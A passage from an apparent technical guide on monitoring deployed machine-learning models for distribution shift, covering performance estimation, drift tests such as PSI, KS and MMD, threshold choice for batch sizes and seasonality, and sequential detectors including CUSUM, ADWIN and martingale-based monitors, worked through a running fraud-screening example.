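Their method, PAPE, trains a second classifier to tell current cases from reference cases by their inputs. If $h(x)$ is the probability it gives that case $x$ is a current one, and there are $n_s$ reference cases and $n_t$ current ones, each reference case gets the weight

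$$w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}$$

With equal numbers of reference and current cases, $h$ is 2/3 for the hard group, so its reference cases get a weight of 2 and the easy group's get 0. PAPE then recalibrates the confidence scores on the weighted reference data. The scores drop from 96% to 94%, which raises the estimated error rate to the correct 6%.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data from 2015 to 2018, using 959 combinations of data set and model and 36,557 batches of 2,000 cases. It outperformed the earlier methods on every performance measure. They also proved that its error in estimating accuracy is no larger than the calibration error that remains after reweighting. PAPE assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed. It also needs reference cases that resemble the current ones, because it cannot reweight a type of case that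 the reference data don't contain.

### Why concept drift defeats these estimates

Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers. The example model still makes 900 decisions an hour with an estimated 2% chance of error and 100 with a 22% chance, but it now gets 68 of the 900 wrong instead of 18. The true error rate is now 9%, while the estimate remains 4%. The right answers have changed, but the estimate hasn't, because the inputs, predictions and confidence scores look the same as before.

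A better statistical method cannot solve this. A fixed model calculates its predictions and confidence from the inputs, so every signal built from these is a function of the inputs alone. If the input distribution $P(X)$ stays the same, so does the distribution of the signal, and

$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{concept drift})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no drift})$$

If drift changed how outcomes depend on inputs but left the distribution of unlabelled data unchanged, a monitor using only that data, with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given hour, would still have exactly a 1% chance of an alarm in an hour of drift. More unlabelled data would not raise that chance.

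Concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. These monitors may then raise an alarm, but their estimate of the damage can still be badly wrong. Fraud is difficult because attackers have a reason to make their payments look ordinary.

Evidence from outside the model can help. Solozobov lists customer complaints, staff overrides and manual review rates among seven categories of proxy signal. These signals can reflect a change in the right answers, but they take days or weeks and also respond to policy, staffing and the season. Solozobov also rates disagreement between several models as moderately able to detect concept drift. That rating is too high for models that haven't been updated since the drift began, because their disagreement depends only on the inputs. Disagreement becomes informative if one of the models has been trained on newer outcomes.

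### Correcting many cheap labels with a few true ones

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, published in February 2026, combines a small number of true labels with many labels generated by another model. At each time step there are $n$ cases with a true label $y_i$ and $N$ cases without one. An auxiliary model, which may be larger than the deployed model $f$, generates a synthetic label $\tilde y$ for all of them. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* estimates the risk at that step as

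$$\hat R_t=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde x_j),\tilde y_j\big)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)-\eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde y_i\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the error rate according to the synthetic labels. The second term corrects that rate using the cases that have both labels. The number $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels, and the monitor can adjust $\eta$ using past data.

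Suppose reviewers check 200 of the example model's decisions in an hour and find 16 errors, or 8%. Counting errors with the auxiliary model's labels gives 10 in the same 200, or 5%, so the labels understate the error rate by 3 points. On the other 800 decisions, the labels give 48 errors, or 6%. With $\eta=1$, the estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%. The audit alone would have given 8%, because by chance it contained slightly easier cases than usual.

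The estimate is unbiased even if the auxiliary model is poor. The model's synthetic labels have the same average error in both groups of cases, so these errors cancel out on average. A better auxiliary model reduces the random variation, which allows an earlier alarm.

The monitor averages these estimates over time and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running risk exceeds an upper bound on the original risk plus the tolerated increase. The chance of ever raising an alarm while the running risk stays within tolerance is at most $\delta$, a probability the owner chooses. This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the synthetic labels, but the truly labelled cases must be a random sample of current cases. Early fraud reports are not a random sample, since they contain far more fraud than ordinary payments do. The method reduces the number of true labels needed but does not make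 them arrive sooner.

The experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. In an image-classification test with gradually worsening noise, the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised its alarm around step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor using only the true labels. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the test. In a question-answering test on a language model, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised its alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only true labels did so at about step 530.

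The synthetic labels therefore shortened the delay by 20% in one test and 12% in the other. Stronger auxiliary models led to earlier alarms. With $\eta$ adjusted automatically, the average alarm in the language-model test came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest model. However, most of the experiments set $\delta$ at 25%, which many owners would find too high. Auditing one case in 16 would also require about 62 checks an hour in the running example, enough work for five people if each check took five minutes.

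### Whether proxy evidence is enough

Solozobov examines how long an owner can rely on proxy signals while waiting for outcomes. The study scores the available evidence from 0 to 1 by combining completeness (the share of decisions with known outcomes), freshness (how recent those outcomes are), reliability (the model's performance) and representativeness (how closely current data resemble the reference data). Evidence that scores below 0.5 counts as insufficient.

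The data come from IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 online payments over 182 days, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored inputs, scores and uncertainty in five later windows of 30 days. The study measures performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent with the share of frauds that the model flags. Three artificial shifts grew stronger from window to window:

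| Artificial shift | Windows in which proxies responded | F1 in the last window |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.142 |
| Noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.123 |
| Noise in three inputs and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |

The zero follows from the design, because the monitors received the same inputs as without a shift. The perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look, because Solozobov counted a response when the proxy-based score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without the shift. A live monitor cannot make that comparison. The proxies also responded to the input noise in the first window, even though the noise barely changed F1 (0.179 with it and 0.178 without it).

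In a separate simulation, the evidence score fell below 0.5 after about 32 days without any drift. By day 60 it was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 when the right answers changed. These figures depend heavily on the chosen weights and on freshness decaying by about 2% a day, and Solozobov acknowledges that other settings would give different results. Reassurance from proxies should therefore expire after a set time, which each owner has to choose, unless true outcomes renew it.

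The same payments also show that a shift in inputs can be weak evidence of harm to a model's performance. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) split the data at the midpoint in time while screening data sets for a retraining study. Of 428 features, 190 had shifted at a significance level of 0.001, where chance alone would produce less than one. Yet the model's performance fell only for some ways of dividing the period. The model was a simple linear one, and a stronger model might have depended more on the features that shifted.

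Drift was also hard to detect from true outcomes. Fraud is rare, which made the error record volatile. As a result, in 51 of 54 configurations, ADWIN, a detector that looks for changes in the average error, used up its retraining allowance on false alarms before the drift began.

### Choosing a warning signal and a confirming signal

Geng and colleagues distinguish between a shift in the data, doubt about the model's reliability, and confirmed degradation. Confirming degradation requires labels or other external evidence, but they recommend taking reversible protective measures as soon as there is doubt. A model's owner can apply this by using a fast signal to start an investigation and a slower one to justify a costly response.

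Suppose outcomes in the running example now take 30 days, but a reviewer can establish the right answer to any case in five minutes. The owner could choose the signals as follows:

1. **Find the latest time for confirmation.** The deadline is 20 hours, and the decision and the fallback need 2 and 4 hours, so confirmation must come by hour 14.

2. **Choose the warning signal from past data.** Replay old periods for which outcomes are now known. Keep the signals that moved when errors rose and stayed quiet when they didn't. Estimated performance is a good first candidate because its unit is the error rate. Schema checks should run in any case, since a broken feed may need an immediate response.

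3. **Choose the fastest confirming signal that measures actual errors.** Use full labels if they arrive in time. Otherwise, audit a random sample of recent decisions. In 300 cases, reviewers would expect 12 errors at the normal rate and 27 after the jump. If 19 or more errors count as confirmation, the audit catches the jump about 95% of the time and wrongly confirms a harmless shift about 3% of the time.

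4. **Add up the delays.** Two hours of decisions give the monitor 2,000 cases for its estimate. The audit takes 25 hours of work, so five reviewers need 5 hours. Confirmation comes at hour 7 and the fallback takes over at hour 13, after 650 extra errors.

5. **Keep a random audit running without a warning.** Otherwise, concept drift with unchanged inputs would never trigger an investigation. To collect 300 checked cases in 14 hours, reviewers would have to check about 21 an hour, which occupies two people day and night. Because this audit repeats, it needs a stricter alarm threshold than 19 errors, and therefore more cases. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) offers a cheaper approach, requesting labels only when the uncertainty of its performance estimate passes a threshold, and then for the most uncertain cases. That suits gradual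 shifts, but it can miss new mistakes among the cases where the model is confident, so part of the audit should remain random.

6. **Decide what to do if nothing can confirm the harm in time.** A reviewer can phone a customer to ask about a suspicious payment, but nobody can look up whether a new borrower will default next year. The lender can act on the warning alone with a limited, reversible measure, such as smaller loans or manual review of the riskiest applications. If even that costs too much, the lender has to accept a longer deadline and a larger loss.

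## Comparing batches of data without constant false alarms

Most monitors of inputs and predictions work in batches. They collect recent cases, measure how far these differ from the reference data, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Random samples from the same source differ by chance, so the threshold has to allow for this, but the most common thresholds don't depend on the number of cases in the batch.

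### Measuring the difference

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether current applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a model. The monitor sorts the values of a feature into $B$ bins. If $q_j$ is the share of reference cases in bin $j$ and $p_j$ is the share of current cases, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{B}(p_j-q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

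Suppose the example model screens card payments, and its owner chose bins that each hold a quarter of the reference payments:

| Payment amount | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Lower middle | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Upper middle | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |

The PSI is 0.133. By a rule of thumb from the 1990s, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, one from 0.1 to 0.25 warrants investigation, and anything higher may mean the model has to be rebuilt. Other guides, such as *Metric Hub* (2026), use 0.2 as the threshold for a significant change.

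The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If $F_q(x)$ and $F_p(x)$ are the shares of reference and current cases with values up to $x$, then

$$D=\max_x\,|F_p(x)-F_q(x)|$$

In the table, the two lower bins hold 50% of the reference payments but 35% of the current ones, so $D$, measured at the bin edges, is 0.15. The KS test converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. Teams often raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%. With a large reference set and $n$ current cases, this happens when $D$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.043 for 1,000 cases.

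PSI depends heavily on the bins. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, start with ten bins of 10% each and change their shares to 5% and 15% alternately. The PSI is 0.275, high enough to reject the model, but merging neighbouring bins reduces it to 0. An empty bin makes the PSI infinite or undefined. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports that only 4 of 1,800 simulations with automatically chosen bins gave a usable PSI. It addresses this by adding a tiny amount to both shares inside the logarithm.

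PSI and KS examine one feature at a time, so they miss a change in how features combine. If large payments used to come from old accounts and now come from new ones, the distributions of payment size and account age may both stay the same. Kernel tests compare all features together, using a function $k$ that is close to 1 for similar cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The best known, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), calculates

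$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are reference cases and $y$ and $y'$ are current ones. If the distributions match, cases are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is 0. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the monitor shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recalculates, many times over.

A classifier-based test trains a model to tell current cases from reference cases, as PAPE does to reweight its data. If the model does clearly better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen, the distributions differ.

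### Why PSI misfires on small batches

When nothing has changed and the reference set is large, $n\times\text{PSI}$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $B-1$. A smaller reference set of $N$ cases adds noise of its own, so the expected PSI without drift is roughly

$$E[\text{PSI}]\approx(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average score of 0.18 for a batch of 50 cases, 0.09 for 100 and 0.045 for 200. The average for 50 cases is nearly at the 0.2 threshold. If the reference set is only as large as the batch, these figures double.

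Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors (PSI, KS, a classifier and two kernel tests) over 30 simulated days without drift. The data were about 30,000 records from Adult Income, a public data set with 14 features. With a threshold of 0.2, PSI raised alarms on most days until the batches reached about 150 cases:

| Batch size | Expected PSI without drift | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
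|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.6 |

The number of features explains part of this. At 50 cases, the PSI of a single feature with ten equal bins exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time. With 14 independent features, at least one exceeds it on 99.8% of days. But at 100 cases, the same calculation predicts only about 7 alarm days, and Singh counted 29. The chi-square approximation is somewhat low for small batches, but not by nearly that much. A likely cause is nearly empty bins, which inflate the PSI. Many features in this data set are categories coded as numbers, and these don't divide into ten equal bins. Singh's advice to use PSI only above roughly 200 cases may therefore be too lenient for data with more features or rarer values.

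With a fixed threshold, larger batches can also make a real shift less likely to trigger an alarm. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) simulated a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1, using ten bins and a threshold of 0.25. The alarm fired in 55% of batches of 50, 25% of batches of 100 and 0.03% of batches of 500. The alarms in small batches came mostly from noise. Even without any shift, 24% of batches of 50 exceeded the threshold.

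### Fitting the threshold to the batch

The owner can calculate a threshold for the batch size in use. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe a simulation that works for PSI, KS and similar measures:

1. Draw an artificial batch at random from the reference shares, with as many cases as a real batch will have.
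2. Calculate the PSI between this batch and the reference shares.
3. Repeat many times, say 10,000.
4. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the artificial batches exceed, or whatever false-alarm rate the owner has chosen.

Du Pisanie and Visagie found that for ten equal bins and large batches, the 5% threshold is about $16.9/n$. For the example model's hourly batch of 1,000, that is 0.017. The usual threshold of 0.1 is about six times as high, and PSI never reached it in a million simulated batches of this size without drift. A team that uses 0.1 on large batches will have almost no false alarms from chance, but it may miss real shifts.

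In very large batches, a threshold that allows only for chance is too sensitive. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a feature that splits 50–50 in the reference data and 50.5–49.5 in a batch of 100,000. The KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although most lenders would ignore so small a change. With 13.5 million records in each sample, the gap needed for significance is about 0.0005, according to *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022). That study found no support for the idea that such tests predict changes in performance, but the models it followed performed steadily throughout, so there was no decline to predict.

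Large batches need a threshold for the size of change that matters. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance $\delta$, instead of whether it has moved at all. The idea is good, but their recommended $\delta$ shrinks as the batch grows, so large batches can still trigger alarms over very small changes. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, $\delta$ is about 15 borrowers per category, or 0.15 percentage points. They link $\delta$ to batch size partly to keep a mathematical approximation valid. An owner can choose a fixed tolerance, such as two percentage points per bin, and avoid the approximation by running the four-step simulation with artificial batches drawn from shares already shifted by that much. Several patterns of shift fit within the tolerance, so the owner should simulate the ones that give the highest PSI.

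### Many features and many days

Suppose a monitor tests 100 features once a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Without any drift, it raises five false alarms a day on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

Related features tend to raise false alarms together, which makes alarm-free days more common but leaves the average at five a day. If each day's alarms put the example system into its fallback for 10 hours, the model would be out of use about 40% of the time even without any drift.

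The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 100 tests a day, each p-value must fall below 0.05% to raise an alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that day to at most 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For batches of 1,000, the KS threshold rises from 0.043 to 0.064, and the owner would need batches about 2.25 times as large to bring it back to 0.043.

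The paper's tables show no reduction in false alarms from the correction, but Singh credits it with reducing them substantially. For KS and both kernel tests, the false-alarm counts with and without it are identical at every batch size. The paper gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 features is about 0.0036. Singh also claims that the correction reduces sensitivity, but the table of detection rates has no corrected results.

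The uncorrected KS counts are also suspicious. Fourteen independent tests at 5% should produce an alarm on about 15 of 30 days, but Singh reports fewer than 0.5 days on average. The software may already have been applying a correction. The kernel tests need no correction for the number of features, because each test gives a single p-value for all the features together.

All of Singh's results come from one data set, and the drift-free batches are random draws from the reference data. Real days without drift differ from one another by more than chance, so a live monitor would probably raise more false alarms. The PSI results agree in direction with the theory and with Potgieter and colleagues' simulations, so they are believable as a warning. The comparison between detectors is weaker evidence. For example, MMD never detected a shift in the age feature, even one of 20 years, while KS detected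 the 20-year shift on 90% of the drift days. But Singh doesn't mention rescaling the features, so those with large values may have dominated MMD's measure of similarity.

Correcting for the number of features doesn't account for repeating the tests over time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, a daily monitor still raises one about every 20 days, and an hourly monitor about every 20 hours. Limiting hourly tests of 100 features to one false alarm a year would mean raising an alarm only when a p-value falls below about one in a million. The KS threshold for 1,000 cases would then be 0.085, roughly double the uncorrected one. That is acceptable if harmful shifts are large, but the monitor would miss many small ones.

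The Bonferroni correction also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which is impossible for a monitor that runs indefinitely. *What Changed?* (2026) calls repeated testing at every block invalid under continuous monitoring. Tests designed to be updated at every observation avoid this problem.

### Differences that are neither chance nor drift

A correction for chance doesn't help if the two sets of data differ because of how the team collected them. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They divided the rows into 50 consecutive blocks and changed an artificial label in some of them. The KS test with a Bonferroni correction raised an alarm on every block, including those without changed labels.

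Two identifier columns caused the false alarms. The reference sample came from the first rows of one table and the current samples from the first rows of each block, so they contained different identifiers. This produced a KS gap of about 0.20 regardless of drift, while the real change in the label produced a gap of only about 0.06. Pullu and colleagues suggest sampling both sets the same way or removing such columns, but have not yet tested either. Removing identifiers is sensible in any case, because new account numbers will always differ from old ones.

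A fast approximation of MMD did much better. Its threshold came from 29 blocks without injected drift, so the threshold reflected the ordinary variation of the data as well as chance. The method detected 80.4% of the blocks with strong drift and raised false alarms on 3.2% of those without. It detected nothing when the injection changed fewer than 0.6% of labels.

The large number of rows makes these figures look more reliable than they are. Twenty-nine blocks are too few to estimate a 1% threshold, and some of them were also used to calculate the false-alarm rate. The test used the altered label, so the results don't show that it could detect concept drift from inputs alone. Still, past quiet batches are a better basis for a threshold than a rule of thumb, and the owner of the example model would collect 720 hourly batches in a month.

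### Larger batches take longer to fill

Bigger batches reduce noise but delay the alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* separates this delay into the time needed to accumulate the images and the time the detector needs to process them. It measures only the processing time, because accumulation depends on how fast images arrive in each application. For example, a drone that takes one usable image every ten seconds needs almost 11 minutes to fill the study's largest window of 64 images, however fast the detector runs.

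The study also tried methods that score each image on its own, which removes the delay of accumulating a window of images. Most took less than a millisecond per image, but they were poor at separating shifted images from normal ones. When set to catch 95% of shifted images in one of the tests, they also flagged 83% to 88% of normal ones. The window tests looked stronger, but the study judged them by the share of shifted windows they flagged, and a detector that always raised an alarm would get a perfect score on that measure.

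At 1,000 decisions an hour, the example model fills a batch of 200 in 12 minutes, so the owner can easily collect batches large enough for PSI. For a group that receives 5 decisions an hour, the same batch takes 40 hours, twice the 20-hour deadline. The owner could use fewer bins for that group. With three bins, the expected PSI without drift is about 0.044 for 45 cases, about the same as for 200 cases with ten bins. The group receives 45 cases in 9 hours. However, PSI misses changes within a bin, and using three bins instead of ten makes each bin wider.

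The first batch after a shift often mixes old and new cases. If the example owner uses separate four-hour batches and the shift begins halfway through one, the first batch made up entirely of new cases is complete six hours after the shift begins. In the worst case this takes almost eight hours, which is nearly all the time set aside for detection. A four-hour sliding window tested every hour would contain only new cases within five hours of the shift, but it requires four times as many tests.

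*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) shows how large this effect can be. Its monitor used 30-day windows and missed 27 of the 479 windows after the onset of drift. When the researchers started counting 30 days later, it missed none of the remaining 449, so all 27 misses were among the first 30 windows. Leaving out the first month is fair for checking whether the monitor eventually recognises drift, but a response deadline includes that month.

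### Choosing the reference period

In Pullu and colleagues' study, the MMD approximation raised one false alarm in each scenario, apparently on the same block every time. The statistic for that block was about 20 times its usual value, which they attribute to daytime traffic patterns. If a monitor of the example model compared Monday morning's payments with an average over the whole month, it might likewise raise a false alarm every Monday. A stricter p-value threshold would not help much, because the difference is real.

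One solution is to use batches that cover a complete cycle, but a week-long batch takes too long to collect when the deadline is 20 hours. The owner can instead compare each hour with the same hour of the same weekday in earlier weeks. Eight weeks provide 8,000 reference cases, which add little noise to the comparison with a batch of 1,000. The threshold should also come from those same hours, since some hours vary more than others.

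Yearly cycles need more history. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) describes a marketplace for business services that used a system to flag customers whose spending was about to shrink. The system was trained on labels that compared six months of spending with the previous six. By this measure, 2.4% of customers were declining when the comparison was made in April and 9.3% in October. One flagged customer's spending was at an all-time high.

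Islam and Mohammed instead compared each period with the same months a year earlier. This removed about half of the declines in the training data, and after retraining, the list of customers for staff to contact fell from 119 to 79. Their study concerns training labels, not drift detectors, but a monitor that compares this month's inputs with last month's has the same flaw.

The year-earlier comparison needs at least a year of extra history, and it stops raising alerts when a customer declines and then stabilises. A drift monitor would have the same problem. If a shift happened 13 months ago, the reference data already includes it, so the monitor detects no difference even if nobody repaired the model. A second comparison, with a fixed reference set from a period when the error rate was known to be acceptable, detects both this shift and the slow drift that week-by-week comparisons miss.

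The reference data also have to change, or the monitor will keep raising alarms about a shift that the team has already dealt with. The method in *What Changed?* replaces them with data from after the shift as soon as an alarm sounds. That is reasonable if the team has retrained the model or shown that the shift is harmless. If the example owner did this while the error rate was still 9%, the monitor would treat the faulty period as normal and raise no alarm. The owner should therefore replace the reference data only after true outcomes or an audit show that the error rate is acceptable.

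## Monitoring continuously with a known false-alarm rate and delay

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the owner fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Live monitoring tests repeatedly, which raises that chance. Suppose the owner recalculates the p-value for the example model's overall error rate after each batch of outcomes, and raises an alarm the first time it falls below 5%. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% by the fifth equal batch and 19% by the tenth. It approaches 100% if the owner never stops, because each check gives random variation another opportunity to push the p-value below 5%.

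A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever the average loss so far exceeds a limit, has the same weakness. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule and found that it followed the true risk well but raised many false alarms.

A continuous monitor needs a false-alarm guarantee that covers all its checks together. The guarantee can set an average time between false alarms, or it can limit the chance of ever raising one.

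### CUSUM step by step

Walter Shewhart's control charts, an early tool of factory quality control, compare each new measurement with fixed limits and ignore the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that this makes them slow to detect small changes. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, published in 1954, adds up the evidence instead. For the example model it works as follows:

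1. Choose the normal error rate, 4%, and the rate to detect, 9%.
2. Start a score at zero. When an outcome arrives, add the logarithm of how much likelier it is at 9% than at 4%. An error adds $\ln(0.09/0.04)=0.811$, and a correct decision subtracts 0.053.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$.

If $f_0$ and $f_1$ give the probability of an outcome $x_t$ before and after the shift, the score is

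$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0$$

In a normal hour with 50 outcomes and 2 errors, the changes add up to about −0.9, so the score stays near zero. At a 9% error rate, it rises by about 1.2 an hour. Without the reset in step 3, months of normal operation would build up a large negative score, which a shift would have to cancel before an alarm could sound.

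### The limit on speed

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such monitor can be. He fixed the mean time to a false alarm at $\gamma$ observations or more and looked at the worst-case average delay, taken over every possible moment of change and every possible run of data before it. He needed the worst case because no procedure has the shortest delay for all moments of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains. For large $\gamma$, the smallest achievable delay is about

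$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\sum_x f_1(x)\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how different the new distribution is from the old one. It equals the average amount of evidence in one observation after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the limit by noting that a monitor must collect $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence before it stops, and each observation supplies KL units on average. The paper aims to detect when a language model starts making things up, and estimates that each token (a word or part of one) supplies about 3.5 units. One outcome in the running example supplies 0.0243 units, about 1/144 as much.

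Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as $\gamma$ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the mean time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$, so a threshold of $h=\ln\gamma$ is always high enough.

Suppose the example owner now gets outcomes for only 50 randomly chosen decisions an hour, still 6 hours after each decision, and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. Then $\gamma$ is 50,000 labels, and

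$$\mathrm{KL}=0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.04}+0.91\ln\frac{0.91}{0.96}\approx 0.0243,\qquad \frac{\ln 50{,}000}{0.0243}\approx 445$$

At 50 labels an hour, 445 labels take 8.9 hours, which is longer than the 8 hours set aside for detection. At 60 labels an hour, the delay is about 7.5 hours. If each label takes a reviewer five minutes, the higher rate requires five people working at once instead of just over four. If outcomes arrived for all 1,000 decisions an hour, the delay would be about 34 minutes.

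These figures are first-order approximations, which are accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and here they are too pessimistic. By a more exact calculation, the threshold $\ln 50{,}000=10.8$ would produce a false alarm only about once in eight years. Lowering it to about 6.6 gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours and cuts the average delay to around 240 labels, or 4.8 hours. The owner can find this threshold by running many simulations at the normal error rate, and should also simulate the delays, because roughly one detection in ten would still take more than 8 hours.

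Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. The table assumes 50 labels an hour, one false alarm per 1,000 hours, and a CUSUM tuned to each new error rate:

| Error rate jumps from 4% to | KL | First-order delay | More exact delay | Extra errors in the more exact delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.081 | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 170 |
| 9% | 0.024 | 8.9 hours | 4.8 hours | 240 |
| 6% | 0.0045 | 48 hours | 19 hours | 380 |
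| 5% | 0.0012 | 179 hours | 52 hours | 520 |
| 4.5% | 0.0003 | 690 hours | 130 hours | 640 |

KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the shift, so halving a small shift quadruples the delay in the first-order formula. After a jump to 6%, detection alone would take almost the whole 20-hour deadline. Outcomes, decision and fallback would take another 12 hours, so the response would come after 31 hours. The 620 extra errors by then would still be within the tolerance of 1,000.

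CUSUM also depends on the error rates that the owner chose. In the version tuned to 9%, the running sum falls on average at any error rate below about 6.2%, so it would detect a jump to 6% only by chance. Tuning it to 6% would slow detection of a jump to 9% only slightly, from 5 hours to about 6. If the normal rate were really 4.5%, false alarms would come about every 300 hours instead of every 1,000.

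*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) removes part of this dependence by estimating the new distribution from a short window of recent data and using that estimate in the usual score. With a suitable window, the method reaches the same first-order delay as if the new distribution were known. It still assumes a known distribution before the change, a known family of distributions after it, and independent observations. If the normal error rate varies with the time of day, no single distribution describes the period before the change, so the owner should compare data from the same time of day or set a separate normal rate for each hour.

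### ADWIN's adjustable window

ADWIN, by Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, needs neither error rate in advance. It keeps a window of recent outcomes and lets the data determine its length:

1. Add each new outcome to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, drop the older part and report a change.
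4. Otherwise, keep everything, so the window grows while the data are stable.

For parts of $n_0$ and $n_1$ outcomes, with $n$ in total and variance $\sigma^2$, the permitted difference is

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}+\frac{2}{3m}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}$$

The owner chooses $\delta$, which limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. A long window can detect small changes, and a short one detects large changes quickly, so the owner doesn't have to guess in advance how fast the data will change.

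This flexibility makes detection slower. To match one false alarm per 50,000 labels, $\delta$ would be 0.00002. If the window held 10,000 normal outcomes, the formula would require about 1,400 more to detect a jump to 9%, or 28 hours at 50 an hour. Common implementations test fewer splits and apply a milder correction, which shortens the delay.

ADWIN also flags improvements, which need no protective response. It drops the older data after a change, so the owner needs a second check against a fixed limit to tell whether the model has recovered.

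### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

CUSUM and ADWIN eventually raise false alarms if they run long enough. Another family of monitors limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm by measuring evidence of drift as the winnings of an imaginary gambler.

The gambler starts with £1 and bets on each outcome that the error rate has risen above 4%. The odds must be fair if it hasn't. One fair bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.25 after an error and by 0.948 after a correct decision. At a 4% error rate the average multiplier is

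$$0.04\times2.25+0.96\times0.948\approx1$$

so the gambler can't expect to gain. At 9%, errors come often enough for wealth to grow by about 2.4% per label in the long run.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches £100. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1%. Otherwise, a gambler who stopped at £100 would have average wealth of more than £1, which fair bets rule out. In general, if $M_t$ is wealth at time $t$ and the alarm threshold is $1/\alpha$,

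$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha \mid \text{no shift})\le\alpha$$

This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. It holds however often the team checks, so peeking does no harm.

A test martingale is a wealth process that starts at 1, never goes negative and has no expected gain or loss when there is no shift. A test supermartingale may also lose on average, but not gain. An e-process is more general. Its expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the gambler chooses to stop, for every distribution that counts as normal.

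The multipliers 2.25 and 0.948 are the same likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses. CUSUM resets to zero whenever its sum would fall below zero, while the gambler's losses carry over.

### "Ever" and "on average" are different guarantees

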